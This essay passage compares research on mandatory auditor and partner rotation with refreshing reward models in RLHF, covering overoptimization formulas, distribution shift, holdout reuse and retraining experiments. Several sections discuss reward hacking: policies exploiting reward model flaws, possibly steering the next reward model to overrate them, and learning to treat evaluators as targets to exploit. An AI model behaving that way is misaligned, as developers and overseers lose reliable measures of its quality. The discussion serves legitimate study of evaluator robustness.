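The small pool of firms also limits what a fresh look can achieve, because the Big Four follow largely the same international auditing standards and train people for the same work. Suppose a company's accounts contain 100 misstatements over many years, and each audit firm would miss 20 of them. If the two firms' mistakes are unrelated, the successor will miss 20% of what its predecessor missed, leaving four undetected. Now suppose that both firms miss the same ten misstatements because their standard tests don't cover them, and that each firm misses another ten of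 the remaining 90 at random. The successor will miss all ten of the shared ones and about one of its predecessor's other ten. That leaves about 11 undetected instead of four, even though each firm still misses 20 on its own.

Nobody knows how much the Big Four's mistakes overlap. British inspectors found that 25% of the audits they checked at the seven largest firms in 2021–22 needed improvement, but that figure does not show whether the firms made the same mistakes. There are reasons to think the overlap is incomplete. The firms compete with each other and have their own specialists. A new auditor also has no past decisions of its own to defend, and is usually happy to find an error it can blame on the old one. Rotation should therefore help most with mistakes caused by loyalty, habit or embarrassment, and least with errors that come from methods every large firm uses.

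Joint audits are the EU's main attempt to add a different kind of auditor. In a joint audit, two firms share responsibility for one opinion, so each has a reason to check the other. The regulation also presents joint audits as a way for smaller firms to gain experience with large companies. Joint audits may also have an advantage over ordinary rotation, because a company can replace one firm while the other stays and keeps its knowledge of the business.

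France makes joint audits compulsory, but few companies elsewhere have chosen them. Willekens and colleagues found that joint audits became slightly more common in countries that extended the ten-year limit for companies using them, and no more common in other countries. Among financial companies, the share using joint audits almost doubled where the extension was available. The Jacques Delors Centre concludes that the incentive is too weak and wants large companies to appoint at least one audit firm from outside the Big Four.

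This would do more for diversity than pairing EY with PwC, for example, but a firm with different methods is not necessarily better. The center accepts that smaller firms sometimes lack the people and skills for these audits. It therefore recommends starting with shared audits, in which the smaller firm examines part of the company while the main auditor remains responsible for the whole opinion. That protects quality, but the smaller firm learns the job under one of the Big Four and may pick up the same methods.

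## Replacing only the partner, and evidence from audit files

Partner rotation brings in a new lead accountant but keeps most of the audit firm's knowledge of the client. (A developer who retrains a reward model but keeps the old preference data makes a similarly partial change.) Changing only the partner should bring much of the benefit of firm rotation at a lower cost if firm rotation works because a new person looks at the accounts, but it should do little if firm rotation works by ending the audit firm's commercial interest in the client.

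Some of the research on partners also draws on auditors' own records of their hours and corrections, not just on companies' published accounts.

### Italy, where partners and firms both rotate

Since 2006, Italy has limited audit partners to six years with a client, in addition to its nine-year limit for audit firms. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, used the two limits to separate the effect of a new partner from that of a new firm. They studied 227 listed non-financial companies from 2006 to 2012 and found 150 mandatory partner changes. The audit firm also changed in 76 of these and stayed the same in the other 74.

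Horton and colleagues estimated the effect of a new partner, and then any further effect of a new firm. A new firm always brings a new partner, so comparing firm changes with ordinary years would mix the two effects. Suppose a new partner reduces abnormal accruals by three points, but losing the old firm's knowledge raises them by three. Changing firms would then seem to make no difference, even though the new partner had helped.

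They used three measures, each of which counts overstated and understated profit alike. The first was a version of the working-capital formula described earlier. The second was the size of accruals that cash flows, sales growth and fixed assets could not explain, and the third was growth in unpaid customer bills that was out of line with sales. The table shows how much each measure fell, as a share of its average, when a new partner took over.

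| Measure | Compared with all other years | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal working capital | 36% | 33% |
| Unexplained accruals | 26% | 29% |
| Unexplained customer bills | 26% | 27% |

The estimates in the last column are less certain, and two of them are significant only at the 10% level. A new firm brought no further improvement on any measure. In the comparison with all other years, it made abnormal working capital significantly worse than a new partner alone would have.

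New partners seem to have reduced extreme figures in both directions. This makes the result more convincing than the third-term effect in the earlier Italian accruals study, where understated profits became more understated. Companies with new partners were also somewhat less likely to report a profit just above zero. That finding is weak, but it doesn't depend on a formula for accruals, and reporting a profit just above zero was one of the few measures that agreed with both sets of inspection results in Aobdia's comparison.

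The size of the effect is harder to believe. Average abnormal working capital was 10.1% of total assets, so a 36% reduction is about 3.6% of assets. The median was only 4.2%, so a reduction that large would have removed most of the typical company's abnormal working capital. A few companies with extreme figures probably account for much of the effect. Also, 40 of the 150 changes happened in 2006, because the new limit immediately applied to partners who had already served six years.

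Horton and colleagues warn that the benefit of a new partner may depend on a limit on how long the firm can keep the client. A new partner who corrects an old mistake may embarrass a colleague and damage the firm's reputation, and the client will probably resist. If the firm expects to keep the client indefinitely, both partners may prefer to leave the mistake alone. But if a competitor will take over within a few years and may expose the mistake anyway, the old partner has a reason to avoid mistakes and the new one has a reason to correct them. Italy has never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so its data can't show whether partner rotation would work by itself.

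### A second partner with three years left

The two Italian limits are poorly matched. If the first partner serves the full six years, the second has only three before the whole firm must leave. Italy raised the partner limit to seven years in 2013, which can leave the second partner with two.

In *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026; online 2025) found lower audit quality at companies whose partners had a shorter horizon of this kind. They give three reasons. A partner who will leave soon has less to gain from the client, the previous partner doesn't pass on enough unwritten knowledge, and the next partner doesn't provide enough of a check. The first reason resembles Elitzur and Falk's argument that auditors take less care as future business runs out.

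The third reason conflicts with Horton and colleagues' explanation of their result, which is that partners are careful because a competitor will soon see their work. The findings are also hard to combine, since a partner who takes over in year seven is both new and short of time. Perhaps such partners look closely in their first year and invest little afterward. Horton and colleagues focused on the year of the change, so they could have found the early gain without seeing a later decline.

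By contrast, the accruals study of Italy before 2006 found stricter accounts in the audit firm's last three years. Partners had no compulsory limit then, so the one in charge in year seven could have led the audit from the start. After 2006, many partners reached the firm's final years knowing much less about the client. The earlier strictness may have required both an audit firm with no renewal to win and a partner who already knew the company. If so, regulators could avoid some of the harm by setting a limit for audit firms that divides evenly into partner terms, such as ten years split into two five-year terms.

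### Corrections in Chinese audit files

Published accounts show only the result of the negotiation between a company and its auditor. Suppose a company's draft accounts show a profit of 50 million, and the auditor finds that 3 million of it belongs to the following year. The company publishes a profit of 47 million. A researcher who sees only the 47 million cannot tell whether the auditor corrected the accounts or the company got them right at the start.

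In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used a Chinese dataset of these corrections, known as audit adjustments. Auditors made them more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. Supporters of a fresh look would expect the increase after the change. The increase before it suggests that departing partners took extra care because a colleague would soon read their files. Lennox and colleagues call this a peer review effect, and Horton and colleagues call it an embarrassment effect.

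A change in the auditors' behavior is a simpler explanation for the additional corrections in both years than a decline in the quality of the drafts. A company may take more liberties in its drafts when a new partner doesn't yet know its habits, but this would not explain the increase in the departing partner's last year, when that partner knew the company best. Some of the corrections may still reflect excessive caution, as in Korea.

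This agrees with the accruals evidence from Italy that a new partner can help. The agreement is useful because an adjustment requires the auditor to find a problem and get management to accept the correction, which is close to DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. Other Chinese research also suggests that a new partner can help. *How Do Various Forms of Auditor Rotation Affect Audit Quality?* (Firth, Rui and Wu, 2012) compared compulsory and voluntary changes of partners and firms, and found that auditors qualified their opinions more often after compulsory partner changes.

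However, the Chinese rule is an especially mild form of replacement. Horton and colleagues point out that two partners are responsible for each audit in China, and only one rotates. In Taiwan both must leave, and a 2009 study by Chi, Huang, Liao and Xie found no improvement in reporting there. This may mean that a fresh look works best when a senior person who knows the client stays. But the results could also differ because the Taiwanese study looked at companies' reporting and the Chinese one at auditors' corrections.

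The prospect of getting the client back may weaken the effect. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that Chinese partners who returned to former clients after the compulsory break tended to treat them more favorably, judging by how often they qualified their audit opinions. A long break makes this less likely, which supports the international ethics code's increase in the break from two years to five.

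### Hours and restatements in the United States

American results are much less favorable. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) uses confidential PCAOB data to study the US five-year limit on audit partners. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), the data covered about 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. These companies made up about 85% of the value of the US stock market.

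Gipper and colleagues found no evidence that audit quality declined on average over a partner's five years, and little sign of a benefit when a new partner arrived. Audit hours rose and fees fell after the change, then both reversed over the partner's term. Italian companies that changed audit firms had also paid less at first for more hours. In the American case no new firm had bid for the work, so a wish to win the client cannot fully explain the lower fees. The client may have used the new partner's arrival to renegotiate.

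The audit hours are also evidence against the embarrassment effect. Horton and colleagues report from an earlier version of the study that departing partners spent fewer hours on the audit in their last two years than in the previous three. A partner worried about a successor's criticism should have spent more. In Winn's experiment, auditors also cut their effort before a rotation. Experienced partners may need fewer hours to do the same work, so the decline doesn't prove that they became careless, but it gives little sign that they took extra care.

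Companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a partner change, but the accounts for those two years were no less likely to contain misstatements. These findings are compatible because the announcements can concern earlier years' accounts. Suppose a new partner arrives in 2012 and discovers an error in the 2010 accounts. The 2012 announcement is evidence that the new partner looked carefully. If the company discovers in 2014 that its 2012 accounts were wrong, the new partner missed that error. The American data therefore suggest that new partners find some old mistakes without preventing more new ones. Abnormal accruals did not fall after the change either, so a researcher relying on them would have overlooked the discoveries.

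*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a different method and reached a slightly worse conclusion. US companies rarely disclosed partner changes, so the researchers searched 1.3 million regulatory filings from 2003 to 2019. Together with a few cases from correspondence with the SEC, this gave them 171 changes forced by the five-year limit. They found no material improvement after these changes. If anything, accounts audited by new partners were more likely to need correction later, particularly when the audit firm was also fairly new to the client. This would make sense if the firm's files hold much of the knowledge, since a newer firm has less to give its new partner. But misstatements are rare and the sample is small, and the researchers urge caution.

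Gipper told CPA Practice Advisor that audit firms probably prevent much of the disruption by preparing for it. The incoming partner often shadows the outgoing one, and firms put more effort into risky and complex clients. This preparation costs money and might also reduce the benefit of rotation, because a partner who has spent months learning how a colleague sees the client may no longer bring a fresh view. Similarly, a new audit firm may adopt the opinions in a handover file. Gipper and colleagues found that the transition was more disruptive and more likely to affect audit quality when several members of the team were new to the client at once.

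### Why results differ between countries

The findings differ more by country than by type of evidence. Auditors' own corrections in China and accruals in Italy suggest that a new partner helps. In the United States, neither accruals nor the rate of new misstatements shows an improvement.

One reason may be how much pressure auditors already face. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed Chinese companies that changed partners between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after the change, but mostly in provinces with weak legal development and many competing audit firms. It did not improve where the law was more developed or a few large firms dominated. This comparison within one country is more informative than one between China and the United States, which differ in many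 other ways. The finding also fits the American result, since American auditors face frequent lawsuits and PCAOB inspections, and a few firms audit most large companies.

Italy fits this explanation only in part. Its auditors are much less likely to be sued than American ones, but the Big Four audited 86% of the observations in the study by Horton and colleagues. Horton and colleagues suggest instead that partner rotation needs to be backed by firm rotation, which fits Italy and the United States. It fits China poorly, because partner changes seem to have helped there even though listed companies faced no general limit on how long they could keep an audit firm. A successor's check might work through either route, if the departing auditor expects the successor to look closely and to have little reason to hide any problems.

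*Mandatory Audit Rotation*, a dissertation covering several countries, found less earnings manipulation and quicker recognition of losses after countries adopted firm rotation. But audit quality was lower in the years just before and just after a company changed firms. In China, by contrast, auditors made more corrections in both years when only the partner changed. This suggests that auditors lose more knowledge of the company when the whole firm changes than when one partner does. The dissertation recommends detailed handover files for this reason. Reporting may have improved overall after adoption because auditors expected someone to check their work later, but governments often tighten several accounting rules at once, so other changes could also explain it.

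### Arthur Andersen's clients in 2002

The collapse of Arthur Andersen forced all its clients to replace their audit firm at the same time. Singer and Zhang found that misstatements at these companies ended sooner. However, *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) found no significant improvement under the new auditor among former clients that had extreme abnormal accruals and cut their ties with Andersen.

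The two studies measured different things. Suppose a company wrongly added 10 million to the value of its inventory in 2000 and left the error in its accounts. The abnormal accrual appears only in 2000, when the value jumps. In 2001 nothing changes, so accruals look normal although the accounts are still wrong. If a new auditor finds the error in 2002 and the company corrects its earlier accounts, the 2002 accruals may look normal as well. Singer and Zhang would count the discovery as a success, but a study comparing accruals before and after the switch could miss it.

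The discovery of misstatements is probably a better measure here than accruals, which predicted audit failures poorly in the work of Rajgopal and colleagues. Still, Singer and Zhang's result doesn't establish that the new auditors were responsible, because directors, investors and regulators also had reason to examine the accounts of any company that Andersen had audited. Krishnan, Raghunandan and Yang (2007), in *Were former Andersen clients treated more leniently than other clients?*, raise two reasons why the new auditors might have been stricter. They may have feared lawsuits because of the client's past association with Andersen, or they may have been correcting lax audits. Only the correction of lax audits would be a benefit of a fresh look, and that benefit would be larger than usual if Andersen's work had been unusually poor.

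Some clients followed their Andersen team to its new employer. This is the reverse of partner rotation, because the firm changed but the people stayed. Those companies got new methods and supervision but little fresh perspective. The companies that Blouin and colleagues tested had left their Andersen teams, so the old team's presence can't explain why their accruals did not improve.

Andersen's clients also had to change auditors only once, in 2002, whereas repeated changes are central to compulsory rotation. Their new auditors could hope to keep them for decades, so they had a strong reason to learn the business, but they had no fixed date on which a competitor would inspect their work.

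## What replacing a reward model can fix in theory

Much of the debate about auditors concerns fees, reputation and the hope of reappointment. A reward model earns no fees and has no client to lose, so those arguments don't apply to it. But a new reward model, like a new auditor, may have less information than its predecessor, make different mistakes or repeat the same ones.

### Which audit mechanisms carry over

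The table sets the main mechanisms from auditing beside their nearest equivalents in training.

| Mechanism in auditing | Equivalent for a reward model |
|---|---|
| The auditor gives way to protect future fees | None |
| The auditor takes more care because a successor will check the work | None |
| The auditor becomes friendly with the client, or complacent | None while the reward model is frozen |
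| A new auditor doesn't know the client | A new reward model may lack what the old one learned from earlier comparisons |
| A new auditor brings a fresh view | A new reward model has different errors of its own |
| Large audit firms miss the same things | Reward models with the same training data overrate the same flaws |
| Managers choose a lenient successor | Developers choose a successor that flatters their current policy |

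A long-serving auditor may become more lenient over the years, but a frozen reward model gives a particular response the same score throughout training. The main problem for reward models is that the policy adapts to them. Companies also adapt to their auditors. For example, a finance director who has sat through six audits may know which warehouses the auditor never visits. This adaptation is a side issue in most research on rotation.

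Developers therefore need to track how far the policy has moved, rather than how many years the reward model has been in use. A reward model can score a million responses from an unchanging policy without becoming less accurate, but an afternoon of intensive training can move the policy to responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. A calendar limit like the EU's ten-year limit on auditor tenure would be a poor rule to copy.

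Knowledge is easier to preserve when replacing a reward model than when replacing an auditor. Suppose last year's annotators marked down answers with invented citations, and the policy stopped inventing them. A successor trained only on this year's comparisons will see few invented citations and may not learn to penalize them, so the policy can start inventing them again. The developer can prevent this by keeping last year's comparisons in the training data, whereas an audit firm can't keep everything a departing partner knows. But a developer who labels new data with the old reward model's scores also passes on that model's errors, just as a handover file can pass on a departing auditor's.

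The choice of a new reward model still matters, although only the developer has an interest in it. A team under pressure to show progress may prefer a reward model that gives its current policy high scores. That model probably shares some of the old one's errors, since training has already fitted the policy to the old one. Testing candidates on responses that people have judged independently is safer.

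### How true quality rises and falls during training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization, and later work still starts from their formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Let R be the gain in true quality, as scored by a gold reward model. For best-of-n sampling they found

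R = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades and turns into decline. (This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.) Both values vary by method and depend on the reward model's size and training data. Logarithms are natural. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 100 responses gives about 3.6, so d is about 1.9.

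The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models under test had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it up to n = 60,000. Formulas with adjustable constants can fit almost any curve after the fact, so this advance prediction is good evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, shows experimentally that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. Those methods have no separate reward model to swap, so refreshing them means collecting new comparisons.

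In a hypothetical reinforcement-learning run with α = 0.3 and β = 0.08, true quality peaks at 1.25 at a distance d of about 15.6. By d = 30 it has fallen to 0.84, although the reward model's own score may still be climbing. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

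Refreshing could raise the peak. If the developer uses k reward models in turn, each for an equal share of the distance, the formula becomes

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With two reward models and a total distance of 30, each covers a distance of 15 and adds 1.25, for a total of 2.50 instead of the 0.84 from one model. Going from two to four adds 1.66, the same as going from one to two, so each extra replacement adds less than the one before. The benefit is also proportional to β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they should gain less from a refresh.

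These gains assume that distances add up from one stage to the next and that α and β stay the same throughout. For β to stay the same, each new reward model must score the policy's current responses as accurately as the first one scored the starting policy's. Taken literally, the formula also implies that refreshing often enough can raise quality without limit. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the stages became too short, and they left testing this to later experiments that retrain the reward model during training.

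Refreshing a reward model does nothing for the part of the problem that α captures. Gao and colleagues connect α with random noise in the scores, since picking the highest-scoring response partly means picking the one whose score is most inflated by error. They connect β mainly with distribution shift, the policy's move to unfamiliar responses. If they are right, a replacement that is no more accurate than the original helps mainly by covering the responses the policy now produces.

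### Why more of the old data does not cure distribution shift

Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse. The starting policy writes answers of 100 to 300 words, and the reward model can only represent quality as a straight-line function of length. It learns, correctly for these answers, that longer is better. Training then pushes the policy to 600 words. A million more comparisons between answers of 100 to 300 words would only give a more precise estimate of the line's upward slope.

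*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that fitting a reward model to the starting policy's responses finds the best approximation of people's preferences for those responses. Once the policy has moved, a different approximation would usually be better, and even unlimited data from the starting policy will not find it. The proof assumes that the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption in practice.

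New labels on answers of 400 to 600 words would make the line slope downward. The reward model would then rank long answers correctly but short ones incorrectly, so training might push the policy's answers below 300 words and make another refresh necessary. A more flexible reward model could learn the whole curve from both sets of comparisons. Retraining therefore loses more of what the reward model had learned when the model is too simple to fit the old and new comparisons together.

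Reweighting the old comparisons is cheaper because it needs no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues weight each pair by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to write both responses. If each response has become ten times as likely, the pair counts 100 times as much. But a few unusual pairs may then determine most of the reward model's behavior, and any mistakes in their labels do more harm. Reweighting also can't add information about responses missing from the old data.

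How far can a fixed set of comparisons take a policy? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. The gain grows with K until K reaches roughly the logarithm of pM. After that, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement.

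The limit holds however the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. Swapping among reward models trained on the same data may correct a bad fit, but it can't raise the limit. More data of the same kind raises it slowly, since ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful KL divergence. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so that figure can't be used to schedule refreshes.

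Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about as well, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact square-root form.

Every comparison in that experiment used responses from the unchanged starting policy, and the theory assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on how good the responses are. A developer who collects comparisons of the current policy's responses breaks this assumption, because training has already selected those responses for high scores. These comparisons might do better than the limit suggests. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work whether they do, which is the most important question for refreshing reward models.

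### When new comparisons repeat the old error

New comparisons of the current policy's responses do not always correct the reward model error that the policy has learned to exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If a policy trained against it apologizes in every response, annotators who compare two new responses will see an apology in both, and the reward model cannot learn from their choices whether apologies deserve a high score. Adding some older responses without apologies would let annotators compare responses with and without them.

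Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze this loop mathematically. A change in the policy affects both its current score and the data from which the next reward model learns. Standard training ignores the effect on later data. They show that the policy can then keep moving toward poor responses that score well, while retraining on them reinforces the error. In their small experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, as in the example about length.

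The proof assumes that each retraining has a single best solution and that the reward model gets close to it before the policy changes again. Large neural networks don't meet the first assumption. The result therefore shows that refreshing the reward model can make matters worse, but not how often it does.

Gauthier and colleagues propose making the policy account for its effect on the next reward model. In their analysis, a policy that anticipates correction has less incentive to exploit a temporary error. But the same equations give a bonus to responses that would lead the next reward model to overrate them, so foresight is not obviously safe. A company that expected to train its own next auditor would have a similar temptation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies and evaluators often settle on shared blind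 spots as they adapt to each other.

### The related problem of reusing test data

Statisticians faced a version of this problem before reward models existed. A researcher usually fits a model to one set of data and checks it on a holdout set, which is data kept aside for testing. The first check is fair, but if the researcher keeps revising the model in response to the results and retesting it on the same holdout set, the model gradually fits chance features of that set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, explicitly compares this problem to the one with reward models, because in both cases earlier results determine what the same evaluator scores next.

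Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a reused holdout set can be. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes each and held out half of the points. They also labeled every point at random, with even odds, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. Their simulated researcher kept only attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout set.

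Using a fresh holdout set for every test would prevent this, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of tests, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. Their alternative is to reveal less about the holdout set. A program compares the researcher's result on the training data with the result on the holdout set. If the two roughly agree, it reports only that they agree. If they don't, it gives an estimate with some random noise added. This tells the researcher that something is wrong but reveals little about chance patterns in the holdout set, and it prevented the false result in the coin-flip experiment.

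A developer could do something similar by keeping a second evaluator out of training and consulting it only occasionally, to decide whether to stop training. It would stay useful longer because the policy would never train on its scores. If the team kept adjusting the training run to raise those scores, however, the second evaluator would slowly become another optimization target.

Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than theory allows. When researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the old and new images rather than to years of reuse. This is only mildly reassuring about reward models, because a researcher tries a limited number of designs and learns one accuracy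 figure from each, while a training algorithm gets a score for every response and adjusts the policy directly to raise it.

The comparison also fails because different things need replacing. Lambert argues in a lecture that overoptimization is a measurement problem, because the reward model's scores rise on held-out prompts as well as training prompts. A policy that has learned to pad its answers will pad them for new questions too, and the reward model will still score them highly. New test questions would reveal that a researcher had overfitted a holdout set, but here the developer needs a different evaluator or new human judgments.

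### A worked example of own and shared error

A simple model shows what a second evaluator can detect. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = quality + shared error + own error

The three parts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Their standard deviations are 1 for quality, 0.5 for shared error and 1 for own error. Their variances, 1, 0.25 and 1, add up to 2.25, so the score has a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring answer scores about 3.76.

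Each part's share of that 3.76 is proportional to its variance, under Gao and colleagues' rule for normally distributed noise. Quality makes up 1 ÷ 2.25 of the total variance, so it contributes 1.67. Own error also contributes 1.67, and shared error contributes 0.42. The answer is better than average, but its score is more than twice its actual quality.

A second evaluator then scores the chosen answer. It has the same shared error, but its own error is independent. Its average score is 1.67 + 0.42 = 2.09, so the drop from 3.76 reveals the incumbent's own error. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives the general reason, which is that the bias from choosing the best-looking result has an upper limit that depends on how much information about the errors went into the choice. The second evaluator's own error did not influence the choice, so it averages zero.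 Both evaluators still overrate the answer by the same 0.42, because the shared error did influence the choice.

The second evaluator is less useful as a simple replacement, and combining it with the incumbent works better. If it is as good as the incumbent and chooses from the same 100 answers, the answer it scores highest also has an average quality of 1.67, because the developer has exchanged the incumbent's own errors for the new evaluator's. This is consistent with the formula for repeated refreshing, in which replacement leaves α unchanged.

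| Evaluator that chooses among the 100 answers | Quality of the chosen answer | Shared error in its score | Own error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent alone | 1.67 | 0.42 | 1.67 |
| Worse successor alone (own error of 1.5) | 1.34 | 0.34 | 3.02 |
| Average of incumbent and worse successor | 1.75 | 0.44 | 1.42 |
| Average of incumbent and an equally good successor | 1.90 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
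| Average of very many equally good evaluators | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Perfect evaluator | 2.51 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the incumbent with the worse successor lowers quality by 0.33, but averaging the two raises it by 0.08. The worse evaluator is still useful because its own errors partly cancel the incumbent's. With equal weights, averaging helps as long as the successor's own error has a standard deviation below about 1.73. A developer who knew the sizes of the errors could give the incumbent 69% of the weight and raise quality to 1.80. This favors adding an evaluator over replacing one. A joint audit similarly lets a company bring in a new firm while another stays.

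Averaging also increases the shared error in the winning answer's score, from 0.42 to 0.56 down the table. As the evaluators' individual errors cancel, the shared error accounts for more of the remaining differences between answers and so has more influence on which one wins. Even averaging an unlimited number of such evaluators would fall 0.27 short of a perfect evaluator.

The result depends heavily on how much of the error is shared. If the two sizes are swapped, so that shared error has a standard deviation of 1 and own error 0.5, the incumbent's choice still scores 3.76 and still has a quality of 1.67. But a second evaluator would now give it 3.34, which looks like reassuring agreement, and averaging two equally good evaluators would raise quality only to 1.72. The difference between two evaluators' scores contains only their own errors, so comparing them cannot reveal the errors they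 share. Finding those takes human judgment or an evaluator with a different origin, and researchers have begun to measure how far weaknesses carry over between AI judges.

### What the one-shot model leaves out

True quality never falls in this example, however many answers the developer selects from. The best of 10,000 answers would have an average quality of 2.57, up from 1.67 for the best of 100. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise cannot explain the declines they observed. The 100 answers come from a fixed policy, so there is no distribution shift and the evaluator's errors stay the same size. The example therefore leaves out the main benefit of retraining a reward model and probably understates the value of a refresh after long training.

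Real errors can also be much more lopsided than a normal distribution allows. Coste and colleagues note that averaging will not stop a policy from exploiting one evaluator that badly overrates something. If one evaluator in five gives a nonsensical answer 10 points and the others give it zero, the answer averages 2, which beats a good answer that all five score at 1.5. Taking the lowest of the five scores would reject the nonsense, but a good answer could then lose because one evaluator scored it too low. Neither rule helps when all five overrate the same flawed answer.

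The new reward model's errors average zero when it first scores the policy's responses. In training, unlike in a single choice among 100 answers, those errors begin to accumulate as soon as the policy trains against the new model. Habits the policy learned from the old model's errors may also persist. If apologies don't affect the new model's scores, those scores won't train the policy to stop apologizing, although a KL penalty may slowly pull it back toward the starting model's habits. To remove the habit faster, the new model has to score apologies lower.

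The policy may also have learned to exploit evaluators in general, rather than just a particular trick. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which the models they used in 2022 could not do. Wang and colleagues review more recent evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as something to exploit, separate from the task. Such a policy would look for the new reward model's weaknesses from the start. The formula for repeated refreshing assumes the same α and β at every stage, so it would then be too optimistic.

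## Experiments that retrain the reward model during training

Developers were refreshing reward models before anyone used them to train chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Throughout training, people compared clips of the policy's latest behavior, and the researchers continued to train the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

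Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, with poor results. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. They concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". The labels came from the games' true scores, and both versions used about the same number of them, so neither careless annotators nor a shortage of data explains the difference. Later experiments tested how best to retrain and whether retraining still works on language models.

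### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

Wolf and colleagues made the first systematic study of overoptimization across several rounds of retraining. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these comparisons and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), which left plenty of room for overoptimization. They ran almost every version with eight random seeds, and one with four.

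Retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model still had positive gold scores at that divergence. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in every version. Average scores also made the reward model look more accurate than it was. When Wolf and colleagues compared full distributions of scores, the gap between the reward model and the gold model widened again at high KL divergence in every round.

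A developer who retrains in rounds has three choices to make each time.

| Choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The newest; all so far; an equal mix of old and new, no larger than one round's data | All so far was best |
| Which reward model to use | The newest; the average score of all so far; the lowest score from any of them; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
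| Where the policy starts | The original model; the last trained policy; a blend of earlier policies | The original model was most reliable |

Keeping all the comparisons helped most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the advantage had already appeared by the second round. But by the fourth round this version was training its reward model on four times as much data as the others. The equal mix used old comparisons without increasing the total, and it did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having more data, rather than from anything special about the old comparisons. Keeping them all makes sense in either case, since the developer has already paid for the labels, although training the reward model takes more compute each round.

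Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than keeping all the data. With 160 million parameters, however, using either the average or the lowest of their scores came close to matching it by the fourth round. This might help a developer who has kept old reward models but can no longer use the comparisons they were trained on, for example because of a privacy rule. These combinations differ from ensembles of separately trained evaluators because each round's reward model learned from a different policy's responses.

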